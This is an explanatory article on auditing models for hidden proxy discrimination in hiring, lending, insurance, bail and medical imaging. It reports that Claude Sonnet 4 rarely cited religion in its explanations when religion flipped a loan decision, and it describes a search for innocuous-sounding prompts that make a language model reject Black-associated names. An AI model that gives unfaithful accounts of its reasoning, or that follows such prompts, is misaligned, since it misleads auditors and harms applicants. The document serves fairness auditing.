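| Female name or pronouns | Hiring | Higher in five models, by 3 to 5 points |
| Name or affiliation associated with Black people | Hiring | Higher in five models, by 3 to 5 points |
| Spanish language ability | Hiring | Higher in one model (QwQ-32B), by 4 points |
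| English proficiency | Loans | Higher in three models, by 2 to 5 points |
| Formal writing | Loans | Higher in two models, by 3 and 4 points |

Claude Sonnet 4 assessed a pair of loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one and as acceptable in the other. Its explanations mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the cases where this cue flipped the decision.

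The weaker findings need replication, since about a third of the biases have 95% confidence intervals that include zero. When the researchers ran the loan search five times on one model, they found the gender bias every time and the English-proficiency bias four times. The search can find only cues that the language model proposes in step 1, so it may miss a truly tacit cue.

A cue that the model cites can still be a proxy. Living near the job had a significant effect in the hiring task, but the search dropped it because it appeared in the models' stated reasons. As the commuting example showed, distance can stand in for race even when everyone knows the model uses it. Grok 4.1 Fast had few hidden biases partly because its responses mentioned applicants' likely race so often, sometimes as a point in their favour. An auditor looking for proxies should therefore keep the cues that this search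 drops.

### Which cues could be job-related

Speaking Spanish is relevant to a nursing job in a Spanish-speaking neighbourhood, but it is much harder to justify as a criterion for a programmer whose colleagues and customers all speak English. It is also evidence that an applicant is Hispanic. The 4-point effect in QwQ-32B is an average over many jobs, so it doesn't show whether the model was rewarding a skill.

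An auditor can test why a model favors résumés that list Spanish by changing the job as well as the résumé. Suppose that adding Spanish raises the interview rate by 10 points for bilingual support jobs but doesn't change it for programming jobs. The model is then treating Spanish as a skill that some jobs need. If the rate rises by 4 points for both, the job requirements can't be the reason. The model might instead treat any extra language as a sign of general ability, in which case German or Tagalog should help just as much.

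Tan and colleagues ran a test of this kind in Singapore. They compared résumés that differed only in the languages listed, for jobs that didn't require any particular language. The version associated with Chinese applicants won most often in all four models, so a general preference for language skills doesn't explain the result.

Formal writing is relevant when the job involves writing. A press officer's cover letter, for example, is a sample of the work they would do. For a warehouse job, formality mostly reflects schooling and first language, and the employer would need some other reason to reward it. Arcuschin and colleagues found the effect in loan decisions, where the tone of an application isn't itself evidence of income or debt. Tone might still predict repayment, but showing that would require repayment records.

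A hobby can also be partly relevant to the job. Tan and colleagues used a robotics club as a typically male activity and baking as a typically female one, but a recruiter could reasonably take the robotics club as a sign of technical interest. They reply that the groups ranked similarly in male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations. Skills alone are therefore unlikely to explain the gaps, but this result doesn't show how much of any particular hobby's effect comes from the skill it suggests and how much from the sex it suggests.

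### Cues that resist a clean swap

The robotics club example shows a general weakness of matched-input tests. An edit meant to change only the applicant's apparent group may also change their merit. Replacing Morehouse with Emory changes the applicant's education, and removing a gap in employment adds experience. If the model's decision then changes, the auditor can't tell whether the difference in group or in merit caused it.

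Changing one detail may also do too little. In Tan and colleagues' résumés, a model's ability to identify the applicant's sex rose as they added more details. They scored it with F1, on which 1 is perfect:

| Details included | F1 for identifying sex |
|---|---|
| Languages only | 0.47 |
| Languages and activities | 0.77 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.86 |
| All of these and hobbies | 0.98 |

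In the third row, the model could identify most applicants' sex even with no hobby listed. If an auditor changes only the hobby, the other details still point to the original sex, so the decision may barely change even if the model relies heavily on sex. Changing every gendered detail at once would measure that reliance better, but it wouldn't show which detail mattered, and it would replace much of the résumé. An auditor can do both and compare the results. If changing all the details moves the decision far more than any single edit does, the cue is spread across the text.

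Changing one detail at a time is even harder with speech. Tan and colleagues cite a study by Rao and colleagues in which language models rated Indian interview transcripts below British ones because of linguistic features rather than explicit statements about where the speaker came from. Swapping names in a transcript, as Tambe and colleagues did, would leave those features in place. In a recording, accent is also mixed with pitch, speed and hesitation. An actor could read the same answers in two accents but might sound more confident in one, and software that converts accents may add distortions. The auditor can at least score the transcript and the audio separately to find out whether the gap comes from the words or the voice.

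For faces, it may not even be clear which detail to change. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025) used a neural network to estimate five personality traits from the LinkedIn photos of 96,909 MBA graduates. The network was trained on volunteers' photos and their answers to a personality questionnaire. In an earlier validation, its estimates correlated with people's own answers at 0.14 to 0.36, so they accounted for only 2% to 13% of the variation.

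These weak estimates still predicted pay in people's first jobs. The fifth of men with the most favourable estimated traits had first jobs paying 4.3% more than the least favourable fifth, after allowing for race, attractiveness, age, business school and features of the photo. For women the difference was 4.7%. The pay figures are estimates based on job title, company, location and seniority, so they mostly reflect which jobs people got.

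A network might predict who gets better jobs from their faces because faces reveal personality and personality affects careers. It could also do so because recruiters prefer a certain look, even if that look has nothing to do with how people work. Guenzel and colleagues used matched photos to rule out some simpler explanations. The estimates stayed stable when the same people smiled or kept a neutral expression with similar hair and lighting, and were similar in photos of the same person taken about eight years apart. Nobody can run the same test on the trait itself, because no one knows how to make a face look more conscientious to the network without changing anything else.

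Guenzel and colleagues say they don't advocate using the method to screen applicants. They point out that a company could force equal results for every race and still reject individuals for facial features they can hardly change. Gizmodo called the work "AI phrenology". The comparison is fair insofar as the study doesn't establish that people's faces show how well they will do a job. An outside standard based on what the job involves would exclude facial features, however well they predicted pay.

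### A deployed tool with no words to edit

Bommasani and colleagues studied a hiring tool made by the company pymetrics. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed, and pymetrics trained a model for each client to recognise people who played like the client's current employees. The researchers couldn't change one detail at a time because there was no name or college to edit. Instead, they compared outcomes using records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022.

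Across all the applications, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. But US guidelines apply the rule to each job separately. When the researchers tested each position with enough data, 17.6% failed the rule for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin, and 10.6% still failed after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The positions that still failed received about a quarter of all Black applicants' applications. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions failed after the correction.

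The disparities appeared even though the games contained no obvious information about race and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model. Only about 40% of applicants gave their race, so the figures could be incomplete. The study also had no data on how well anyone did the job. Some way of playing the games may be a proxy for race, but the data can't show which one, or whether it has anything to do with the work.

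The researchers couldn't change one detail about an applicant, but they could test the same applicant on different models. They had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models, and every applicant passed at least 52. In the real data, however, 4% of the people who applied for ten positions failed every time, more than would be expected if the decisions had been independent. The callbacks in Kline, Rose and Walters's experiment showed no such excess. If models from one vendor share a tacit cue, the same applicants may be rejected by many employers, and an audit of a single employer won't reveal this pattern.

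### Human reviewers who follow the model

Many employers have a person review the model's recommendations, and that person could in principle catch a bad cue. Wilson and colleagues tested this with 528 people recruited online. For each job, participants had four minutes to pick three of five candidates. Two were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men with equally good résumés, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had to pick more men from one group than the other.

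The recommendations came from a simulated AI system. In the moderate condition, its preference for white candidates matched what the researchers had measured in real embedding models, and they also tested the reverse of that preference. In the severe condition, the system recommended every member of one group and nobody from the other. The results for well-paid jobs were:

| Recommendations | Share favouring white candidates | Chance that participants favoured white candidates |
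|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Without recommendations, people favoured neither group. When the recommendations were moderately biased, people reproduced the system's preference almost exactly, and when the bias was severe, they resisted it only slightly. Even people who thought the recommendations were poor followed them. When the system recommended only non-white candidates for well-paid jobs, they were 45 points less likely to favour white candidates than without recommendations.

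Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand appeared to make people choose up to 13% more candidates who didn't fit a stereotype. But none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that this kind of training works.

The experiment probably overstates how closely a professional recruiter would follow a model's recommendations. The candidates were equally qualified, so participants could follow the recommendation without choosing someone worse, and they would never have to work with the people they chose. Recruiters may override a model more often when it recommends a plainly weaker candidate. But candidates near the cut-off are often close in quality, and a small bias in the model matters most in those cases.

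An auditor can test an employer's own reviewers by giving them matched résumés, showing the model's recommendations for some and hiding them for others. The employer's records should also show how often reviewers overrule the model, and for whom. If reviewers overturn rejections of white applicants more often than those of equally qualified Black applicants, they are adding their own bias. The disparity in the model's recommendations will carry over almost unchanged to the interview list if reviewers hardly ever overrule it.

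## Lending: separating a cue's own value from what it says about group

Lenders eventually learn which borrowers repaid, whereas the researchers who studied pymetrics didn't learn how people turned out. If lenders also know each borrower's group, an auditor can split a cue's predictive value into the part that holds within each group and the part that comes only from revealing the group.

### A phone setting that predicts default

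Suppose a lender has 1,000 past borrowers from group A, 20% of whom defaulted, and 1,000 from group B, 10% of whom defaulted. In group A, 80% of borrowers used a certain phone setting, compared with 20% in group B. Within each group, borrowers who used the setting defaulted at the same rate as those who didn't.

| | With the setting | Without the setting |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 160 of 800 default (20%) | 40 of 200 default (20%) |
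| Group B | 20 of 200 default (10%) | 80 of 800 default (10%) |
| Everyone | 180 of 1,000 default (18%) | 120 of 1,000 default (12%) |

A model that isn't given people's group forecasts an 18% risk for people with the setting and 12% for people without it. Both forecasts are correct on average, so the lender would lose accuracy by ignoring the setting. But the six-point difference disappears when the model is also given the group, because it then forecasts 20% for everyone in group A and 10% for everyone in group B.

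Economists call this omitted variable bias. In a linear model with a yes-or-no cue,

apparent effect = own effect + group gap × difference in group share

The group gap is the difference in default rates between members of A and B with the same cue value. The difference in group share is A's share of people with the cue minus its share of people without it. For the phone setting, this gives 0 + 10 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 6 points.

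Many real cues have some predictive value of their own. Suppose overdrafts are as common in each group as the phone setting was, but also raise the risk of default by 5 points within each group. In group A, 21% of people with an overdraft default, compared with 16% of people without one. In group B, the rates are 14% and 9%. The group gap is now 7 points, so the apparent effect of an overdraft is 5 + 7 × 0.6 = 9.2 points, nearly twice its effect within each group.

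### Averaging group out

Deleting the overdraft from the model would remove both the 4.2 points that come from group and the 5 points that don't. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a way to keep the 5 points. The lender fits the model with group included, so the effect of group isn't mixed into the overdraft's. When scoring an applicant, the lender ignores the person's actual group and averages the forecasts for A and B, weighted by each group's share of the population.

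| | With an overdraft | Without an overdraft | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast blind to group | 19.6% | 10.4% | 9.2 points |
| Forecast with group averaged out | 17.5% | 12.5% | 5 points |
| Forecast with the overdraft deleted | 15% | 15% | 0 |

Two applicants with the same file get the same score, and the lender doesn't need to know a new applicant's group. The method is also more accurate than deleting the contentious cue. In this example, it keeps 79% of the reduction in squared error that the blind model gets from the overdraft. Pope and Sydnor tested their method on data from a US programme that uses statistical profiles to refer unemployed people to job-search assistance.

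With this method, the average forecast is still higher in group A (16.5%) than in group B (13.5%), because overdrafts are more common in A and do predict default. Whether that gap is acceptable depends on the outside standard.

The method is legally awkward because the lender must record a protected attribute, which US credit rules often forbid, and give it a weight while building the model. The adjustment also hurts some applicants. If the lender rejects anyone with a forecast above 12%, an applicant without an overdraft passes under the blind model (10.4%) but fails once group is averaged out (12.5%). That applicant could object that a calculation involving race caused the rejection, even though an applicant of another race with the same file would get the same answer. Prince and Schwarcz's possible legal remedies include requiring firms to use models of this general kind and to collect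 and disclose data on protected groups.

A lender that uses the method may also lose business if its competitors don't use it. Its default forecasts are too low for people with overdrafts, who default 19.6% of the time, and too high for everyone else. A competitor with a blind model could offer better terms to applicants without overdrafts and leave the first lender with the riskier ones.

An auditor can use the same idea to test a cue without changing how the lender scores people. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) describes a version of Prince and Schwarcz's check in which the auditor trains the model with and without the protected attribute and compares how much it uses the suspected cue. Adding the protected attribute would reduce the weight on the phone setting from 6 points to 0 and the weight on the overdraft from 9.2 to 5.

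### Where averaging breaks down

The method assumes that a cue means roughly the same thing in every group. Suppose instead that the phone setting goes with a higher risk in group A and a lower risk in group B:

| | With the setting | Without the setting |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 22% default | 12% default |
| Group B | 2% default | 12% default |
| Forecast with group averaged out | 12% | 12% |

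The setting has no effect on the averaged forecast, although it raises the risk by 10 points in group A and lowers it by 10 points in the other group. The forecast is also too low overall, since 15% of all borrowers default. The setting's effect depends on the weights used for averaging. If the lender gave group A a weight of 80% instead of 50%, the setting would add 6 points to an applicant's forecast. When cues don't interact with group, changing the weights moves everyone's forecast by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking.

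Averaging group out can leave some of the proxy effect in flexible models such as random forests. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, and each split in a tree usually considers only a random selection of the inputs. When group isn't in the selection, the tree may split on the phone setting instead, so some of the proxy effect stays attached to the setting.

Even modest errors in recording group can leave much of a proxy's apparent effect in place. If the lender guesses group from surnames and addresses and mislabels a random fifth of each group, the original phone setting will still appear to add 4.4 points to the risk, down from 6, after the model controls for group. With accurate labels it would add none, which is its true effect. An auditor relying on the guesses would wrongly conclude that most of the setting's predictive value was its own.

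The measured disparity also depends on how an auditor turns guesses about race into labels. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) examines the common practice of assigning people to a race only when the estimated probability passes a threshold. In public mortgage data, with race estimated from location alone, this practice overstated the disparity by an amount that depended on the threshold. An auditor who has to use estimated labels should at least repeat the analysis with several thresholds.

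### Measuring the proxy part of a price

A method from insurance measures how much of a price comes from a cue's link with group. Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination*, start from the fact that a price blind to gender is an average of the prices for men and women, weighted by how likely the customer is to be a man or a woman. They then let the customer's details enter the calculation twice:

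price(x, x′) = cost(x, man) + P(woman | x′) × [cost(x, woman) − cost(x, man)]

Here x determines the expected cost of the claims, while x′ affects only the estimated probability that the customer is a woman. When x and x′ are the same, the formula gives the ordinary blind price. Changing a detail only in x gives its direct effect on the price, and changing it only in x′ gives its proxy effect. For small changes, the two effects add up to the total change in price. For larger changes, such as moving from one occupation to another, the method makes the change gradually and adds up the two effects along the way.

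In the lending examples, the measure gives the phone setting a direct effect of 0 and a proxy effect of 10 × 0.6 = 6 points. It gives an overdraft a direct effect of 5 points and a proxy effect of 4.2. But when the phone setting has opposite effects in the two groups, the measure still gives it the same two figures, and so misses the setting's real value within each group.

Abootalebi and colleagues tried the method on two insurance datasets, with gender as the protected attribute. One covered 100,000 car insurance policies, in which women's expected claims for damage were about 33% lower than those of otherwise similar men. Older policyholders were slightly more likely to be men, and a model that didn't use gender would charge them a little more partly for that reason. The published coefficients imply that this effect adds only about 0.09% to the price per year of age for a customer with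 an average chance of being a woman. Age affected prices mainly through its direct link with claims.

To check that the measure increases when the problem is worse, the researchers randomly reassigned gender so that it depended on age about ten times as strongly as before. The proxy effects grew about tenfold, but the direct effects were still larger.

The other dataset had about 172,000 policies and 11 rating factors, whose meanings the researchers kept secret. Gender could be predicted from these factors with an AUROC of only 0.62. For 1,000 customers, the researchers changed one factor at a time. The median direct effect was 9.6% of the average premium, while the median proxy effect was 0.24%. One category directly lowered the expected number of claims but also made the customer more likely to be a woman, and women claimed slightly more often. These two effects partly cancelled, so the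 total change in price hid the proxy effect.

These small effects come from two portfolios and one protected attribute. Abootalebi and colleagues cite other research that found strong proxy effects for ethnicity in car insurance. They also built the blind prices themselves from simple models of cost and gender. An insurer's real prices may differ from those, and an auditor would have to examine any difference separately.

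### Better modelling or inferring race?

When a lender replaces a simple model with a more flexible one, the new model may predict better because it captures more accurately how risk works, or because it is better at inferring which group a borrower belongs to. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) uses US mortgage data to separate these two sources of improvement, termed flexibility and triangulation respectively.

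The two can look identical in the data. Suppose people with very low or very high values of some variable default more often, and one group has more people at both extremes. A straight-line model can't capture this pattern and gives everyone about the same forecast. A flexible model raises the forecasts at the extremes, and that group pays more as a result. If extreme values cause default, the improvement in the forecasts comes from flexibility. If they have no effect and only indicate membership of a group that defaults more often, they work like the phone setting.

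In a 2020 presentation, Fuster and colleagues compared conventional logistic regression with a random forest on 9.4 million mortgages issued between 2009 and 2013. Both models used the same information about income, credit score and the loan. The random forest was somewhat better at predicting default, defined as falling at least 90 days behind within three years. The data also included each borrower's race, and the random forest was slightly better at identifying Black and Hispanic borrowers, with an AUROC of 0.753 compared with 0.749.

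To find out how much triangulation mattered, they gave the conventional model the borrower's race. If the random forest had done better mainly by inferring race, this should have closed most of the gap between the two models. They then reversed the order, switching to the random forest first and adding race afterwards.

| Measure of predictive performance | Share of the improvement from race when added first | Share of the improvement from race when added last |
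|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 8% | 10% |
| Precision (share of predicted defaults that were real) | 31% | 6% |
| Variation explained (R²) | 8% | 7% |

The rest of each improvement came from the random forest. In an article for VoxEU, the researchers say that most of the improvement came from flexibility, whichever order is used. That holds for all three measures, but for precision the order changes the share due to race by a factor of five, so an auditor should report the results for both orders.

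A proxy effect can account for little of the improvement in accuracy and still have a large effect on borrowers. Default is hard to predict, and even strong risk factors explain little of the variation. In the original example, the phone setting accounts for only 0.7% of the variation in default but raises a person's forecast from 12% to 18%. An auditor should therefore also measure how much the proxy effect changes individual prices.

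Improvements from flexibility can also be unequal. Fuster and colleagues simulated a competitive market in which lenders set interest rates according to each model's forecasts:

| | Conventional model | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants approved | 77.7% | 79.3% |
| Average rate for Black borrowers, relative to the market average | +0.022 points | +0.060 points |
| Average rate for white non-Hispanic borrowers, relative to the market average | −0.083 points | −0.090 points |

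The random forest approved more Black applicants but widened the gap in average interest rates from about 0.11 to 0.15 points. Newly approved borrowers, who pay high rates, account for part of the increase. Among borrowers whom both models would approve, the average rate rose by about 0.01 points for Black and Hispanic borrowers and fell by about 0.02 points for white and Asian borrowers.

The study used conventional mortgage data. A model with thousands of details about a person's phone or spending may infer race much more easily, so triangulation could account for more of its improvement.

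### Digital footprints and raw transactions

Berg, Burg and colleagues (2020), in *On the Rise of FinTechs*, studied digital footprints, the traces people leave just by visiting a website or registering on it. Simple variables from these footprints predicted default about as well as credit bureau scores did. The two complemented each other, so a lender could predict default better by using both.

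In more than 250,000 observations, Berg and colleagues found that the footprints worked about as well for customers without a credit score as for those with one. Footprints could therefore help people who can't borrow because they have no credit history. But *Digital footprints and credit scoring*, by the same researchers on VoxEU, warns of statistical discrimination, judging individuals by the average behaviour of their group.

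The comparison with credit scores measures a footprint's total predictive value, including any part that comes from revealing a person's group. Controlling for the credit score would remove that part only if the score already captured the whole difference in default between the groups. Otherwise, the setting in the phone example would still predict default. To separate that part from the footprint's own value, an auditor has to compare people within the same group.

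A model trained on raw bank transactions may respond to patterns of spending that nobody has named. As with the knee network, the auditor can put the model's score into a regression instead:

default = constant + a × model's score + b × group

If a model is well calibrated overall, *a* is 1 when group is left out. If *a* stays near 1 after group is added, the score's predictive value holds within groups. If *a* falls to 0, the score was predictive only because it revealed group. *a* would fall to 0 for a model that used only the phone setting, and to 0.54 for one that used only the overdraft, because 5 of the 9.2 points are the overdraft's own effect.

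The auditor should run this regression on borrowers the model wasn't trained on, since a model may have memorised its training cases. The result is an average over all the patterns the model uses, so a score made mostly of legitimate evidence could still contain one pattern that works like the phone setting. Lenders also don't know whether rejected applicants would have repaid, so the result is most reliable for people similar to those they approved.

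### Equal approvals from a language model

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, as a mortgage underwriter. They created 1,500 pairs of applications. The two applications in each pair had the same income, credit score, loan, loan-to-value ratio and county, but one had a name associated with Black Americans and the other a name associated with white Americans. The model could only approve or deny each application.

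The model approved 27.13% of applications with Black-associated names and 27.27% with white-associated names. Its decision differed in 22 pairs, favouring the white-associated name in 12 and the Black-associated name in 10. Because so few decisions differed, the test had about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.9 percentage points, so the result is good evidence that names had little or no effect on average under this prompt.

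The researchers then subtracted the model's internal features for each white-name application from those for the matching Black-name application and averaged the results. The length of this average difference grew from almost 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last. Two names associated with the same race produced a much smaller difference. The model therefore encoded race, or something closely linked to it, even though its approvals were nearly equal.

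To test whether this information could affect decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann used activation steering, adding multiples of the average difference to the features of 32 approved white-name applications. Adding 40 times that difference in the middle layers turned almost all of the approvals into denials. Pushing the features of denied Black-name applications in the opposite direction produced few approvals.

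Steering at this strength shows what the model could do rather than what it normally does. The natural difference was about 1% of the size of the features, so multiplying it by 40 makes a change of about 40%, far more than swapping a name would cause. A check using differences between names of the same race flipped far fewer decisions, but those differences were also much smaller. A fairer check would scale them up to the same size.

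Results from two other models make the direction of the effect harder to interpret. Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B also approved applications equally across racial groups while encoding race internally. In Qwen, steering worked best on approved applications with Black-associated names, the reverse of the result in Gemma. In Llama, steering mostly made the output incoherent.

The tests with altered prompts are more relevant to a lender, because lenders write their own prompts. Tripathy and Buckmann had another language model search for instructions that would lower approvals for Black-associated names without mentioning race. These were the best results from four searches, each tested on 500 new pairs:

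| What the instructions emphasised | Approvals, white-associated names | Approvals, Black-associated names |
|---|---|---|
| "Social credibility", judged partly from name and region | 37.6% | 10.0% |
| How well name and location fit those of past homeowners | 24.4% | 2.8% |
| Career and residential background | 15.6% | 7.8% |
| Closeness to a familiar type of borrower | 19.6% | 17.8% |

The two largest gaps came from instructions that told the model to consider the applicant's name. No careful lender would write those, but an instruction to favour applicants who resemble past successful borrowers sounds like ordinary business language. The gap for that instruction was small, and the search was designed to find such gaps. Still, the results agree with Karvonen and Marks's results in hiring, so a lender should repeat the matched-input test whenever it changes the prompt or the model.

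Tripathy and Buckmann also made Gemma discriminate by training it on 500 pairs, which changed fewer than 6,000 of its 12 billion weights and cost less than a dollar in computing. This is weaker evidence of hidden bias, because they explicitly trained the model to reject Black-associated names, and a model that can read names can presumably learn to sort by them. It does show that a fairness test on the original model provides little evidence about a retrained version.

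The researchers recommend testing internal features as well as outputs. Those tests help find decisions that a new prompt might change, but, as with the chest X-ray models, a model should not fail just because it encodes race.

Lenders seldom use language models as complete credit models, since conventional models usually predict better from tables of financial data. They are more likely to have a language model read documents or applicants' messages and pass a score to a conventional model. An auditor can check whether that score predicts repayment within each group, but only with data on real borrowers. The mortgage study used invented applicants, so it had no repayment data. It also gave both applicants in each pair the same county, so it couldn't show whether the model used county as a proxy for race.

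## Putting an undescribed cue into words

Most of the tests so far, such as probing for sex, removing a mailbox or swapping a name, require the auditor to suspect a particular cue first. Regressing default on a lender's score works for unidentified cues, but it doesn't reveal what they are. A description of the cue lets the auditor compare it with the outside standard, look for it at other sites and explain it to the people affected.

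For résumés, Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model propose cues, but it could propose only what it could already name. An auditor can instead start from the model's scores:

1. Generate pairs of examples that are as alike as possible but get different scores.
2. Ask people with no theory about the model to describe the difference.
3. Have other people rate new, unaltered cases for the described feature without seeing the scores.
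4. Check whether the ratings predict the scores, and whether changing only that feature changes them.

The altered examples are called counterfactuals because they show what would have to change in a case for the model to respond differently. Pairs of real cases work less well because any two faces differ in many ways, most of them unrelated to the score.

### What a model of judges found in mugshots

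Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) used this procedure in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* to study how American judges decide whom to jail before trial. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. They trained a network to predict judges' decisions from mugshots, using 22,696 arrests in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, and tested it on another 9,604. Because the network predicts what judges decide, a cue that helps it is probably one that judges respond to, whether or not they know it.

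The network predicted detention from the defendant's face alone with an AUROC of 0.625. Adding the charge, criminal record, age and sex raised this to 0.780. Judges jailed the quarter of defendants with the highest face-based scores 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. The gap in detention rates between people arrested for violent and nonviolent offences was only 4.8 points.

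The researchers altered the faces with a generator trained on mugshots. A second network tried to tell the generator's faces from real ones, which pushed the generator to make them realistic. Without this constraint, changing pixels to raise the score soon produces something that isn't a face. In one of the resulting pairs, the model predicted a 13% chance of detention for one face and 41% for the other.

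Ludwig and Mullainathan first checked the procedure on age, where they knew the answer. Viewers picked the older face 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour. Then 54 people each looked at 50 pairs that differed in predicted detention, guessed which defendant the judge would jail, and learned the right answer after each guess. They started near chance and reached 67% after 30 pairs. Other people who practised on real mugshots reached only 51.4%. Nearly 40% of the viewers said the difference was how well groomed the person looked.

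To find a second feature, the researchers trained a new network on jailed and released defendants matched for grooming and skin tone, then repeated the procedure. This time about 22% of the descriptions referred to a wide or heavy face. Judges were more likely to release defendants who looked well groomed and those with heavy faces.

A separate group of 343 people rated the real mugshots for both features. The ratings show how much of the network's score the descriptions capture:

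| Features | Share of the variation in the network's score |
|---|---|
| Well groomed | 2.5% |
| Heavy-faced | 3.8% |
| Both | 6.0% |
| Age, sex, race, skin tone, four traits from earlier psychology research, and people's guesses about the judge | 22.3% |
| All of the above | 27.3% |

Noisy ratings explain little of the shortfall. Two people's ratings of the same person's grooming correlated at only 0.14, but averaging about 11 ratings per test photo reduced the noise. Correcting for the remaining noise would raise grooming's share from 2.5% to about 4%.

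The two features still seem to matter in court. Detention rates differed by 5.5 percentage points between the best- and worst-groomed quarters of defendants, and by 7 points between the heaviest- and lightest-faced quarters. In a laboratory experiment, people playing the judge were also more likely to jail defendants whose photos researchers had altered to look less groomed or less heavy-faced. The experiment is good evidence that these features can influence people, though the participants weren't judges.

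Fifteen staff members at a public defender's office and a legal aid society showed how tacit these cues are. When asked how judges decide, they mentioned no aspect of a defendant's appearance except race. Their guesses from real mugshots were about as accurate as the network's, but afterwards few mentioned grooming and only one mentioned anything like a heavy face.

### Dermatologists and skin-cancer classifiers

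A medical audit may need experts to describe the cue, because other people lack the vocabulary. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five AI classifiers that judge whether a skin lesion is likely to be malignant. According to HealthITAnalytics, they paired each classifier with generative models that altered photos to look "more benign" or "more malignant" to it. Two dermatologists then independently described what had changed.

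| Cue | Is it medically sound? |
|---|---|
| Pattern of pigment in the lesion | Yes, dermatologists use it too |
| Texture of the surrounding skin | Doubtful |
| Colour balance of the photo | Probably not |

Colour balance depends largely on the camera and lighting, so a classifier that uses it may fail at another clinic. Skin texture is harder to judge because it could reflect sun damage, which raises the risk of melanoma, or mainly the patient's age. An auditor can use the description to decide what to investigate, but someone still has to compare the cue with the outside standard.

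Stanford HAI suggests extending the approach to radiology and pathology. In eye medicine, *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* describes a generator that adds lesions to an image of a healthy retina to make it look diseased, while keeping the blood vessels and optic disc that identify the patient. Experts found the generated images realistic.

The generator in the retinal study is guided by robust classifiers, whose output doesn't easily change when an image changes slightly. Many ordinary classifiers can change their output because of differences too small to see, which would leave viewers with nothing to describe. But an auditor who generates images using a robust substitute for the model under audit has to check that the changes in those images also change the audited model's score. Otherwise the description may fit only the substitute.

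### Comparing maps from several models

A simpler way to look for a cue is to make a heatmap of the pixels that most affect the model's output. Ludwig and Mullainathan made one for a network that estimates age from a mugshot, and it highlighted almost the whole face. Even a precise map shows only where the cue is. For example, a cat detector's map might highlight the whiskers without showing whether longer whiskers would make the animal look more or less like a cat.

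Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, get more out of heatmaps by comparing three models. Their method, OSCAR, uses the model under audit, a reference model trained for the same task on balanced data, and a model trained to recognise a protected attribute such as sex. For each model, it divides the heatmaps into regions, ranks the regions by importance and takes each region's median rank across the test images. It then calculates

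correlation(audited model's ranks − ranks predicted from the reference model, attribute model's ranks − ranks predicted from the reference model)

A high value means the audited model gives extra weight to the same regions as the model that recognises sex, beyond what the task explains.

The researchers tested this on a chest X-ray model they had deliberately biased. Of its 10,000 training images, 4,975 of the 5,000 with fluid around the lungs came from women, and 4,975 of the 5,000 without fluid came from men, so a model could label 99.5% of them correctly by recognising sex. OSCAR's correlation was about 0.9 for one network design and 0.8 for another, and it fell towards zero as the researchers balanced the training data. In the first design, the AUROC of a probe for sex barely changed, from 0.924 for the most biased model to 0.909 for the balanced one. The maps therefore tracked the model's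 reliance on sex much better than the probe did.

OSCAR can locate a cue but can't discover an unsuspected one, because the auditor has to name an attribute and train a model to recognise it. It also works best when the cue stays in one place. In a model that used gender to predict hair colour, reducing the influence of the shortcut regions raised accuracy in the group it served worst from 21% to 75%. For the chest X-rays, the same repair raised it only from 26% to 30% in one design and slightly lowered it in the other. Achara and colleagues suggest that sex shows partly in the shadow of breast tissue, which spreads across much of the image. Signs of race were also hard to remove from chest X-rays by covering one square.

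A single map for the whole dataset can also hide shortcuts that appear only in some images. To find these, *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) makes two maps for every image, one for the shortcut and one for the task, and sorts them into recurring patterns. The auditor can then look at typical images for each pattern. In chest X-rays, the shortcut patterns centred on the breast shadow or areas below the lungs, while the task patterns covered the lungs. A person could use these locations to describe the shortcut.

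They then turned down the shortcut regions inside each model and turned up the task regions. The table gives the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-served groups, before and after, for two types of network:

| Task and shortcut | Vision transformer | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Hair colour, using gender | 23.7 → 19.7 points | 27.6 → 19.9 points |
| Fluid around the lungs, using sex | 36.9 → 24.1 | 41.4 → 41.3 |
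| Type of bird, using the background | 41.6 → 31.9 | 24.2 → 18.8 |
| Tumour in a tissue sample, using the medical centre | 31.6 → 28.5 | 39.8 → 36.3 |
| Melanoma, using the source of the photo | 38.2 → 30.8 | 25.0 → 24.0 |

The tissue samples show why diffuse cues are difficult. Medical centres stain samples differently and use different scanners, so the cue may be a tint or texture that covers the whole image. Suppressing one region would then leave the cue in all the others. Covering the regions with the strongest shortcut patterns lowered accuracy by about 4 points and widened the gap between groups by 8 to 10 points.

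A bright patch on a map doesn't prove that the audited model uses what is there, because a region can also score highly when the audited model and the attribute model both give it unusually little weight. Generated images suit diffuse cues better than maps do because a generator can change the tint of an entire picture, which is how dermatologists could notice colour balance.

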